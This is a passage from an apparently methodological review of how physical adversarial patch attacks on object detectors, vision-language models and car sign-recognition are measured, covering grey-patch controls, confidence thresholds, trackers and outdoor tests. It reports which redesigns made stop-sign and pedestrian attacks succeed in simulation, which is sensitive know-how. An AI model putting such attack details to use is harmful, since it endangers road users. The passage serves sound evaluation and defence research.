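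This argument works only if the precise model moves its box more. If both models ended their boxes at the bottom of the square, the tight box would have an IoU of 0.60 and the loose one 0.48, so the loose box would fail.

The paper doesn't report how tight each model's boxes are, and it gives the number of grey survivors for only two models, both on Waymo. Some of the other counts can be worked out from the failure rates, because each rate is a whole number of images divided by the number of survivors. The rates for Qwen3-VL-2B on the validation set fit only 268 or 273 survivors. Without a patch, it found the person in 323 of the 331 images, so the grey square lowered its detection rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. The rates for GDINO-Base, a version of Grounding DINO, fit 328 survivors, the same number of people it found without a patch.

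Both models found nearly everyone in the clean photographs, so models that look equally good without a patch can differ greatly in how much covering affects them. That supports using a control, whatever the reason for the difference. The explanation about tight boxes is less certain, because MiniCPM-V 4.6 was the second-weakest of the eleven models on Waymo and still went from about 510 detections with no patch to 366 with a grey one, a loss of 14 points.

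### Results for eleven models

The first six models in the table are detectors and the last five are vision-language models. The middle columns split the validation cASR by type of failure, with small rounding differences. All figures are percentages.

| Model | cASR, validation | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere | Clean detection rate, Waymo | cASR, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
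| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 75.5 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 65.8 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 75.2 | 25.3 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 89.8 | 62.1 |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 90.7 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 51.1 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 90.3 | 39.7 |
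| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 86.7 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 87.8 | 5.8 |

The validation cASR ranges from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models. These ranges overlap, which supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion that replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not necessarily make a system harder to attack.

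Finer comparisons are less reliable. The paper notes that InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B both did worse than two of the six detectors, but the gap between PaliGemma and GDINO-Base is 0.3 points, or about one image. The AdvT-Shirt results, which the paper calls its cleanest comparison, involve at most 41 images per model. Each model was also tested with only one patch, trained against that model, so a low success rate could mean that the model is robust or that the patch is poor.

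YOLO26s was more vulnerable than RT-DETRv2 on the validation images, but on the Waymo images its cASR was less than half of RT-DETRv2's.

### No box, a box on the patch, or a box elsewhere

Liang and colleagues call a failure an omission when the model returns no valid box, and a substitution when the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch. They call every other failure a displacement, meaning the box matches neither the person nor the patch.

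The type of failure mostly depended on how the model writes its answer. PaliGemma and InternVL3 begin each location with a special marker, and without it there is no box. A patch could remove the box by making the marker less likely, so over 96% of these two models' validation failures were omissions. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce some box, so a patch can usually only move it.

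This pattern held only partly on the Waymo images. Omissions by InternVL3-2B fell from 56.7% of grey survivors to 4.6%, while displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. GDINO-Tiny changed similarly, with omissions falling from 49.4% to 8.8%. The YOLO models still failed mostly by omission.

Liang and colleagues consider omissions less dangerous because a system can detect the failure when it receives no box. This is true when the model has been asked to locate a person who is certainly there, as in these tests. But a car also receives no box when the road is empty, so it cannot distinguish an empty road from a missed pedestrian unless another sensor or an earlier frame shows the pedestrian.

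A box on the patch alone is dangerous because it can make a person seem farther away. The patch is a fifth as high as a standing person, so software that estimates distance from the height of the box would place someone at 10 m five times too far away, at 50 m.

The "displacement" category is too broad to be very informative. It includes both a box around the upper 45% of the body and a box around a tree across the street. The first would probably still make a car brake. Wu and colleagues classed some such cases separately as partial successes. Publishing the IoU of every displaced box would show how many were near misses.

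Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL-2B's cASR from 20.1% to 95.6%, though the model still never omitted a box. At 0.9, a box of exactly the right size around the 40-pixel-wide person fails if it is three pixels too far to one side. The higher figure therefore mostly shows that the patch shifted the box, and is weak evidence that it hid the person.

### The confidence threshold

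A detector's results depend on the confidence threshold, unlike those of the vision-language models in this comparison, which either return a box or don't. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test at thresholds above and below their defaults of 0.5 for the ordinary detectors and 0.3 for the text-based ones. The table shows cASR in per cent for the text-based detectors.

| Threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
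|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

GDINO-Base has a lower cASR than all five vision-language models at their default settings when its threshold is 0.1, and a higher cASR than all five when its threshold is 0.4. The patch evidently lowered most of these people's scores to between 0.1 and 0.4 rather than erasing them from the detector's output, so whether they counted as detected depended on the threshold.

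The ordinary detectors were less sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the cASR of YOLO11s from 67.2% to 83.8% and that of RT-DETRv2 from 34.7% to 68.6%.

The paper calls its default thresholds canonical, but the GDINO-Tiny example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses a threshold of 0.4, which would raise the model's cASR from 63.6% to 81.2%.

cASR ignores the extra false detections that a low threshold lets in, because one correct box is enough for a detection however many wrong ones accompany it. A detector that covered the image with boxes of every size would be almost impossible to attack by this measure.

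The comparison would be fairer if the evaluator set the thresholds by a fixed rule before testing any patch. Wu and colleagues did this for most of their detectors, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on ordinary photographs. Another option is to set the thresholds so that every detector has the same precision, as Hao and colleagues did for their two image sizes. Either way, the evaluator would have to recount the people still detected with a grey patch at each threshold. Otherwise, people the detector would miss behind a grey patch at the stricter threshold would be counted as successes for the adversarial pattern.

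The wording of the request has a similar effect on vision-language models. Liang and colleagues kept each patch fixed and tried three other wordings. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest cASR of the eleven models with the original wording, but its cASR rose from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7% with the others. The cASR of LFM2.5-VL-3B fell from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. MiniCPM-V 4.6 was therefore the most robust of the eleven only with the original wording.

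### Each model is tested on different people

Each model still detects the object under the grey patch in its own set of images, so two models' cASR values are usually computed on different images. The images in each set are also likely to be the easier ones, and a weak model's set contains only the easiest.

Suppose a set contains 50 easy and 50 hard images, and a patch defeats two models equally often, in 20% of the easy images and 80% of the hard ones. If the first model detects everyone wearing the grey patch, its cASR is 50%. If the second detects only the people in the easy images, its cASR is 20%. The second model appears much more robust, although the patch works equally well against both models on the easy images, the only ones counted in both rates.

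A fair ranking can use only the images that every model still gets right under the grey patch. On the validation set, that leaves at most 273 images, the larger of the two possible counts for Qwen3-VL-2B. On Waymo, it leaves at most 305 of 999, the number InternVL3-2B kept. MiniCPM kept 366, and in principle the two sets might not share any images.

The shared set shrinks with each added model and leaves only the easiest photographs, so evaluators can use it to rank the models but not to predict how often an attack will succeed on the street. Comparing two models at a time would keep more photographs. The evaluator should also publish each model's detection rate under grey, because a model that detects hardly anyone can still have a low cASR.

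The mosquito study rejected and repeated any test in which more than 20% of the control insects died. Under that rule, the Waymo results for InternVL3-2B and MiniCPM would be rejected, because the models missed 69% and 63% of the people behind a grey square, respectively.

### A grey square that helps

InternVL3-2B found 27.6% of the people in the Waymo images with no patch, or about 276 of 999. It found 305 with a grey patch, so the patch must have helped it find at least 29 people it had missed, and more if it also hid some it had found. The paper doesn't discuss this increase, but a plain square in the middle of a small, indistinct pedestrian might make the person stand out. White paper had likewise helped YOLOv2 find the vase at very short range.

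MiniCPM shows a much smaller change of the same kind on the AdvT-Shirt images. Without a patch, it found 39 of the 41 people. Its cASR of 2.5% can only be 1 image out of 40, so it found 40 people with the grey square, one more than without it. The square also covers part of an adversarial shirt in this collection, which might be why it helped, but one image isn't enough to tell.

The extra survivors weaken the paper's claim that none of the counted failures come from poor baseline detection. InternVL3-2B missed the person wearing the adversarial patch in 108 of its 305 Waymo survivors. At least 29 of the 305 show people whom the model also misses when they wear no patch. If all 29 are among the 108 failures, more than a quarter of the "successful attacks" had the same outcome as with no patch. Counting only images in which the model finds the person both with no patch and with a grey one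 would exclude these cases.

These two Waymo results also show how much the choice of measure matters. With the adversarial patch, InternVL3-2B missed 802 of the 999 people, assuming it also missed everyone it had missed with the grey patch.

| Waymo | Raw ASR | Pattern effect | cASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 80% | 11 points | 35% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 67% | 4 points | 10% |

### Distance and printing

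Liang and colleagues don't break down their results by distance or by pixels on target. With the camera from the earlier examples, the patch on a person 40 m away would be only two or three pixels wide in the resized images, too small to show its pattern.

This means that selecting survivors can raise or lower cASR. The people a weak model still finds are probably close and easy to detect, which makes them harder to hide, but the patch on them is also large enough to show its pattern. A stronger model also finds more of the distant people, who are easier to hide but whose patches are little more than coloured dots. PaliGemma's cASR fell from 55.2% on the validation images to 15.4% on Waymo, where it found 86.7% of the people when they had no patch. Distant survivors may explain some of that drop, but they can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-VL-2B found slightly more people on Waymo and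 its cASR rose.

Sorting the existing Waymo results by the height of each person's bounding box would help separate these effects without new photographs. It would also show whether the attacks succeed at distances where missing a pedestrian matters for safety.

The researchers added every patch to the photographs digitally and never printed or filmed one. They designed the patches to be printable, and varied rotation by up to 20° and brightness by up to 10% during training, but the results don't measure how much of the effect would remain after a patch was printed on fabric and captured by a camera.

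Digital pasting makes the control unusually exact, since the two versions of each photograph differ only inside the square. cASR depends on this, because calculating it requires knowing whether the model would have detected the same person in the same view with a grey patch. With a printed patch, the wearer and the light may change between photographs. If the views don't match, the evaluator can still compare overall detection rates, by subtraction or with Abbott's formula, but can't tell which individual detections the pattern prevented.

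## Stop signs seen from an approaching car

A car driving towards a stop sign films it from many distances, so a pattern that hides the sign from a detector at one distance may fail a few metres closer. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this made adversarial stop signs largely harmless to self-driving cars. Other researchers soon refuted part of the argument, but the experiments behind it still illustrate why a test needs controls.

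### The 2017 dispute

Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs until a YOLO detector missed most of them in the digital images. They then printed the altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. A4 paper is 21 cm wide, so a sign that fills the width of the page looks as large from 0.5 m and 1.5 m as a 75 cm road sign does from 1.8 m and 5.4 m.

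In one pair of example photographs, the detector found every sign at 0.5 m, altered or not, and none at 1.5 m. Because it missed even the unaltered sign at 1.5 m, the misses there are no evidence that the pattern worked. Without the unaltered sign for comparison, an experimenter could have concluded that the attack fails up close and always works from farther away.

The results for all 100 signs are less tidy. The table gives detection rates for the prints, with three methods of altering them.

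| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS method | 34% | 33% |

The alterations were part of the printed image and covered nothing, so the difference between the altered and unaltered prints is the pattern effect. For the iterative method, this effect was 36 points at 0.5 m and 1 point at 1.5 m. The attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed, from 71% at 0.5 m to 73% at 1.5 m.

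Distance does not always weaken a pattern. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, and the resulting patterns were coarser. One method lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. They divided the rate for altered signs by the rate for unaltered signs and concluded that this pattern was more effective at 1.5 m. Subtracting the rates instead gives almost equal drops of 20 and 23 percentage points, or six and seven signs.

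The team then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector recognised the real sign from farther away than the printed ones, whether or not they were altered. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective. Comparing an altered print only with the real sign would have made the pattern seem responsible for the shorter range, so the proper control is an unaltered sign printed in the same way.

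The detector rarely misread the altered signs during these drives. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances and angles, and that a car could overcome it by taking a majority vote over recent frames. But the camera recorded only two frames per second. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the car travels 5.6 m between frames, so the camera could easily have missed a short stretch where the pattern worked.

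Their attack was also weak, as they acknowledged. They tried to push every number in the detector's output towards zero, including many unrelated to the sign. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) reported that another team's altered signs, which fooled a classifier given cropped images, did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. It found no evidence of patterns that could fool a detector at varying distances and angles. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), which shares three authors with that paper, described some. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN in 11 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in 63.5% of frames outdoors,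 at up to 30 feet (9 m).

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving systems, cites the 2017 paper as an example of an early belief that later work overturned. The later attacks showed that a pattern can work over a range of distances, but those experiments did not test whether a car that combines many frames would still stop.

Tests also still needed a baseline. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that detectors miss some ordinary stop signs and that signs blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missed signs even without an attacker.

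### One approach, several success rates

A success rate for a whole approach is an average over distances, so it depends on how much weight each distance gets. Suppose a car drives at a constant speed towards a stop sign 0.75 m high, filming it from 50 m to 5 m with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At a distance of Z metres, the sign is 750/Z pixels high in the image, so it grows from 15 pixels to 150.

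At 10 m/s and 20 frames per second, the car records 90 frames over the 45 metres. The sign is under 30 pixels high for the first 25 metres, or 50 frames (56%). It then grows from 30 to 60 pixels over the next 12.5 metres and from 60 to 120 over the following 6.25 metres, so each doubling takes half as many frames as the one before.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, derive that at constant speed, the number of frames showing a sign s pixels high is proportional to 1/s². They found that designers of earlier attacks had instead sampled sign sizes uniformly when making their patterns. If a tester sampled uniformly between 15 and 150 pixels, only 11% of the test images would show a sign under 30 pixels high, compared with 56% under the 1/s² rule.

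Now suppose the detector misses the sign at the following invented rates, and that the car must react between 25 and 15 m.

| Distance | Share of frames | Missed, neutral patch | Missed, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 m | 56% | 90% | 95% |
| 15–25 m | 22% | 3% | 40% |
| 5–15 m | 22% | 0% | 15% |

The same recording then gives three different answers:

| What counts | ASR | Missed, neutral patch | Pattern effect |
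|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame equally | 65% | 51% | 14 points |
| Each distance bin equally | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| Only 15–25 m | 40% | 3% | 37 points |

Counting every frame gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) but the smallest pattern effect, because more than half of the frames were taken at distances where the detector misses nearly every sign anyway. Equal-width bins would give the same result as counting every frame, but the far bin here is wider than the others.

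Assuming constant speed undercounts close frames when the car brakes. A car that brakes evenly to a halt takes twice as long to cover its braking distance as one that holds its initial speed, so it records twice as many frames there. An attack that prevents braking therefore reduces the number of close frames in its own evaluation. Reporting detection rates by distance or by pixels on target avoids this problem and lets readers apply whichever weighting they need.

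### Why hiding a sign in most frames may not be enough

Self-driving systems brake and accelerate based on the output of a tracker, not single frames. The tracker links detections over time and keeps an object in memory through short gaps. Shen and colleagues tested stop-sign attacks in a simulator with a tracker that registered a sign after 4 frames with a detection and dropped it after 40 consecutive frames without one (2 seconds at 20 frames per second).

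The tests covered three attacks at speeds from 10 to 30 mph: *ShapeShifter*; RP2, the method used in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*; and SIB, published in 2019. *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 m. Under this attack, the car ran the stop sign at 10 mph but stopped in time at 15 mph and above. The other two attacks never made the car cross the stop line.

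Speed matters because the tracker drops a sign only after 40 consecutive frames without a detection. In 40 frames, the car travels 9 m at 10 mph and 27 m at 30 mph. With the braking used in the study, it has to start slowing down about 3 m from the line at 10 mph and 26 m from it at 30 mph. To erase a sign already in memory by then, the attack must hide it in every frame from 12 m to 3 m at 10 mph and from 53 m to 26 m at 30 mph. *ShapeShifter* works best in the last 10 m, which helps the attack only when the car is at the slowest speed.

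Shen and colleagues also report the highest success rate in any 50 consecutive frames. For RP2 at 10 mph it was 100%, so the detector missed the sign in 50 frames in a row, more than the tracker's limit of 40, yet the car still stopped. They don't explain why. Perhaps the misses came before the car had registered the sign, when the sign was too small to detect anyway, or perhaps the detector found it again in time. Repeating the measurement with an unaltered sign would help to distinguish these explanations.

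### The system-critical range

Wang, Luo and colleagues define the system-critical range as the distances at which a missed detection can change what the car does. It begins at the minimum braking distance, about 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph, because a car that first detects the sign any closer cannot stop before the line. It ends where the detector finds an unaltered sign only occasionally.

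The researchers measured detection rates by filming printed, full-size signs at the roadside from distances of 45 m to 4 m. They divided this range into eight 5 m bins and a 1 m bin nearest the sign. Then they simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and randomly deleted detections to match the measured detection rate in each bin. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line.

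None of the existing attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the attack success rate reached 71.2% for RP2 on YOLOv2. The paper also gives detection rates for unaltered signs, which can be used to calculate how many of the missed detections would have happened without an attack. The table shows the results for RP2 and for FTE, a 2022 attack, under three weightings.

| Attack and weighting | ASR | Missed, unaltered sign | Difference |
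|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, bins equal | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, frames equal | 74.1% | 72.9% | 1.2 points |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, 5–20 m | 33.1% | 32.5% | 0.6 points |
| FTE on YOLOv5, bins equal | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| FTE on YOLOv5, frames equal | 44.1% | 28.6% | 15.5 points |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 5–35 m | 26.6% | 9.9% | 16.7 points |

FTE on YOLOv5 reduced detection far more than RP2 on YOLOv2, even though RP2 had a much higher attack success rate (ASR). YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, so nearly all of RP2's apparent success comes from the detector's short range. There was no sign with a neutral patch, so the differences between the unaltered and patched signs combine the effect of covering part of the sign with the effect of the patch's pattern.

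Most of RP2's 4.8 points come from the nearest bin, where detection no longer matters. That bin is only 1 m long but counts as much as the 5 m bins. Between 10 and 20 m, where a car at 25 mph has to react, YOLOv2 missed 45% of the signs with RP2 stickers and 49% of the unaltered ones.

The third row for each attack uses the range that reproduces the paper's system-critical averages. These ranges begin at 5 m, which is shorter than the minimum braking distance at any of the three speeds. Using a separate range for each speed would follow the paper's definition more closely.

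### How a small rise in success rate produced many violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. They sampled sign sizes in proportion to 1/s², so that the training images matched what a car sees as it approaches, and restricted the sizes to the system-critical range. The table shows the combined effect.

| Attack and detector | ASR, all distances | ASR, system-critical range | Violation rates after redesign |
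|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The 10% comes from an adjusted version of the attack. On average, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 18 points over all distances and by 38 points in the system-critical range, and the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Matching the sign sizes alone raised the violation rate by 20 points, and restricting the range alone by 28.

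The violation rate can jump like this because the tracker drops a sign only after a run of consecutive misses. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance of 40 misses in a row is 1.5%. If it has a 99% chance, the figure rises to 67%. Real misses usually come in clusters because consecutive frames are nearly identical, but the simulator drew each miss independently. It may therefore have underestimated how often an attack with a moderate success rate makes a car lose track of a sign. The SIB results in the earlier survey have the same weakness, because Shen and colleagues couldn't reproduce that attack and drew its misses at random from published rates.

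The average violation rate includes only combinations of detector and speed at which the car never crossed the line in front of an unaltered sign. This excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 m to stop, and YOLOv2 didn't find the unaltered sign beyond 20 m. A car relying on it would probably run an ordinary stop sign too, and counting such runs would credit the attack with violations it did not cause. (Another table in the paper lists no violations with unaltered signs at any of the three speeds, which is hard to reconcile with these exclusions.)

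Excluding these cases is sensible, but reporting their violation rates with and without the attack would have been more informative. The paper's other tests also show why every comparison needs the unaltered sign. With gentler braking, the car needed about 36 m to stop, and YOLOv5 detected the unaltered sign in only a quarter of the frames between 35 and 40 m. Under these conditions, violations occurred in 20% of runs at 35 mph with the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 and one set of tracker settings, and in 50% with another set. The published comparison doesn't include runs with an unaltered sign under gentle braking, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

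The same problem affects a test with pedestrians in adversarial T-shirts. The original shirts led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned ones in 82%. There is no matching collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt.

Each violation rate also comes from only ten runs. An attack that causes a violation in a quarter of approaches would produce none in ten runs about 6% of the time.

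### Sign recognition in four production cars

A simulated tracker may behave differently from the one in a car sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular brands. The makers don't publish how their systems work. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both.

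The researchers made adversarial stickers using three attack methods and two publicly available detectors, then put them on real signs. They tested 30 combinations of sticker, car and type of sign. They drove each car towards each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in bright sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a speed limit is after passing the sign.

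Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs. The stickers failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in every run of the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against detectors the attacks were not designed for.

To test how long the cars stored a sign's position, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars seem to keep a sign's position stored until they pass it, however long that takes.

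With such a memory, hiding a sign for most of the approach is not enough. Suppose a patch hides the sign in every frame over one half of the approach and in none over the other half. The average ASR is 50%, but the attack always fails because the car detects the sign in one half and keeps it in memory. The memory helps a patch that creates a false sign, because the car needs to detect that sign only once.

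Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate the chance of hiding a sign from a car with this kind of memory as

system-level success = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k, with k = d/(nvt)

where f₁ to fₙ are the frame-level success rates in n equal distance bins, d is the length of the approach, v is the speed and t is the time a car needs to memorise a sign. The distance vt is how far the car travels in that time, so k is the number of opportunities to memorise the sign in each bin. If a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames in every bin and there are five opportunities in all, the estimate is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

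For RP2 on YOLOv2, the average ASR from 0 to 30 m was 56.8%, but the estimate with memory was 6.6%. For SIB the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%, and for FTE 47.5% and 5.2%. The estimates with memory are averages over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second, because the experiments established only that 1 second is enough. At 30 mph, RP2's success rate under the formula falls from 15% if the car needs a full second to 2% if it needs half a second.

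The formula also treats the share of frames in which a sign is hidden as the chance that the car fails to memorise it. At 20 frames per second, a patch that hides the sign in 90% of frames still leaves two detections per second, which may or may not be enough for the car to memorise the sign. The formula also assumes that success in one stretch of road is independent of success in the next, but a badly printed patch or unfavourable light could affect the whole approach. Its results are better read as a warning about average ASR than as predictions for a particular car.

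Memory can't fully explain why the attacks on the production cars failed. The only car without memory resisted all six stickers tried on it, and the car that two stickers fooled had memory. The stickers may have transferred poorly to unfamiliar detectors.

The low speed also gave the cars more opportunities to detect and memorise the sign, since a car takes five times as long to cover the same distance at 5 mph as at 25 mph. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out partial success, because a sticker that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three.

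In the two successes, covering part of the sign might have contributed, because the researchers tested 2 unaltered signs and 12 adversarial ones but none with a neutral sticker. Four other adversarial stickers on the same car's stop sign failed, so covering alone is a less likely cause. Testing a grey sticker of the same shape and in the same position as each successful one would have settled whether covering contributed.

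## Outdoor tests with people and vehicles

Outdoors, the light changes between recordings, and people and cars never follow exactly the same path twice. A difference between two recordings may come from these changes rather than the patch, so a good control matters even more than in a laboratory.

The controls varied across four outdoor tests. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) filmed a pedestrian from a raised surveillance camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filmed a person from a car driving towards them. The other two tests used overhead views of vehicles: the 2022 trial in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* and the June 2026 study *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*.

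| Test | Target | Distance or altitude | Outdoor control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | walking person | 5–30 m | clothes without the pattern |
| Cao and colleagues | standing person | 20–0 m | blank paper |
| 2022 drone trial | moving Jeep | mostly 122 m | Jeep without a patch |
| June 2026 study | parked and moving cars | about 40 m and 60 m | cars without a patch |

Only Cao and colleagues used a neutral patch outdoors, so only their test can separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the paper it is printed on.

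### A walk from 5 to 30 metres

Huang and colleagues covered a whole garment with their pattern instead of printing it on a square patch. The garment hides no more of the body than other clothes do, so the right neutral control is the same garment in a plain colour or random noise. They recorded a person walking from 5 to 30 m away in good and poor light, with the camera 5 m above the ground. They counted a frame as a miss if the class was wrong or if the confidence or IoU was 0.5 or less.

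In good light, all five detectors were stable on the person in ordinary clothes across what the paper calls their effective ranges. Huang and colleagues show these ranges only in scatter plots and do not state a clean range in metres for any detector. In poor light, the effective ranges were 2 to 5 m shorter.

| Detector | Patterned clothes, good light |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | confidence mostly below 0.5 |
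| YOLOv5 | only occasional correct detections |
| Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR | more reliable close up, worse at medium and long range |

Testers can attribute a miss to the clothing only at distances where the detector still finds the person in ordinary clothes, in the same light. Suppose a detector finds a person in ordinary clothes up to 28 m away in good light and 24 m in poor light. A miss at 26 m is evidence for the attack in good light but not in poor light. Huang and colleagues also report that when the person wore the pattern, poor light made the detectors fail at even shorter distances. If the shortest distance at which a detector failed dropped from 15 m to 12 m, while its range for ordinary clothes dropped by 4 m, darkness alone could explain the change.

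The failures of the YOLO models at short range are therefore convincing, but those of Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR at long range are less so. Detection scores tend to fall with distance whatever a person wears, as recall did in the EuroCity photographs, and a loud garment of any design might have pushed them below 0.5 a little sooner. Huang and colleagues did test white, grey and random-noise garments, but only in simulation. YOLOv2 missed 13% to 17% of the people in these garments and 90% of those in the adversarial one, while Faster R-CNN missed about 6% and 79%. An unusual garment alone evidently did little harm there, but the paper doesn't break these results down by distance. (The rates fit a test set of 525 images, not the 3,696 that the paper describes.)

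In their simulated weather tests, the pattern trained on YOLOv2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.7% on a sunny day and 79.2% on a clear night. Darkness accounts for part of this difference, because even without the pattern the detector missed 5.6% of people by day and 30.6% at night. Subtracting these misses leaves 36.1 points by day and 48.6 at night. The pattern still had a larger effect at night, but the gap shrinks from 37.5 points to 12.5.

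Camera height also complicates the distance results. The camera looks down at the person's feet at 45° when the person is 5 m away and at 9.5° at 30 m. A person 1.7 m tall takes up 11.6° of the view at 5 m and 3.2° at 30 m, so a sixfold increase in distance reduces their apparent height by a factor of only 3.6. This doesn't bias a comparison of two garments at the same distance, but any trend over the walk combines the effects of size and viewing angle.

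### Blank paper in front of a moving car

Cao and colleagues mounted a phone camera inside a car and drove at about 7 km/h towards a person who stood still, facing the camera, with an A4 sheet on the chest. When the sheet was blank, YOLOv4-tiny reliably detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. When the sheet carried their patch, the detector missed the person in every frame from about 4 m away until the car reached the person. The table shows the longest gap in detection for this patch and three earlier ones. The last column is calculated from the car's speed.

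| Patch | Frames | Seconds | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12 | 0.40 | 0.8 m |
| NAP | 5 | 0.17 | 0.3 m |
| T-SEA | 9 | 0.30 | 0.6 m |
| Cao and colleagues' patch | 69 | 2.30 | 4.5 m |

The blank sheet covered the same part of the chest, so covering the chest probably didn't cause the 69-frame gap. The three shorter gaps are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report the longest gap for blank paper. In the digital tests, YOLOv4-tiny completely missed at least one person in 23% of images with random patches and in 26% with AdvPatch. Since AdvPatch was barely better than random patches there, its 12-frame gap on the road might also be close to what a blank sheet would produce.

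The longest gap is also sensitive to single detections. One detection in the middle of the 69-frame gap would have cut it to 34 frames, while barely changing the share of frames missed.

Cao and colleagues count a person as missed only if no box overlaps them at all. They argue that a box around only the upper body would still make a car brake, so it shouldn't count as a successful attack. But this rule can also count a missed person as detected if a box around a passer-by touches the target's arm.

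They tested only short distances because they consider attacks from farther away unlikely to pose a significant safety risk. That may be true at 7 km/h, but a car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers 4.5 m in a third of a second, which is too little time to stop. The 2.3 seconds in the table therefore depend on the slow speed as well as the patch.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't match the baseline and attack recordings exactly, so the background, weather, light and relative position of car and pedestrian may have differed. They used the same car, phone and person, and filmed on the same road within the same period. A small change in position seems unlikely to turn a confidence above 0.9 into more than two seconds without a detection. But they don't state how many runs they made, and they could have repeated the 20 m run quickly, since it takes only about ten seconds at this speed.

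### Printed patches that failed from the air

When a camera points straight down, its altitude is the distance to the target in the pinhole formula. The printed patches in the 2022 trial were 4 ft (1.2 m) square, and the drone filmed mostly from 400 ft (122 m). At that height, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would show a patch about 10 pixels wide, while the digital originals were 160 or 320 pixels wide.

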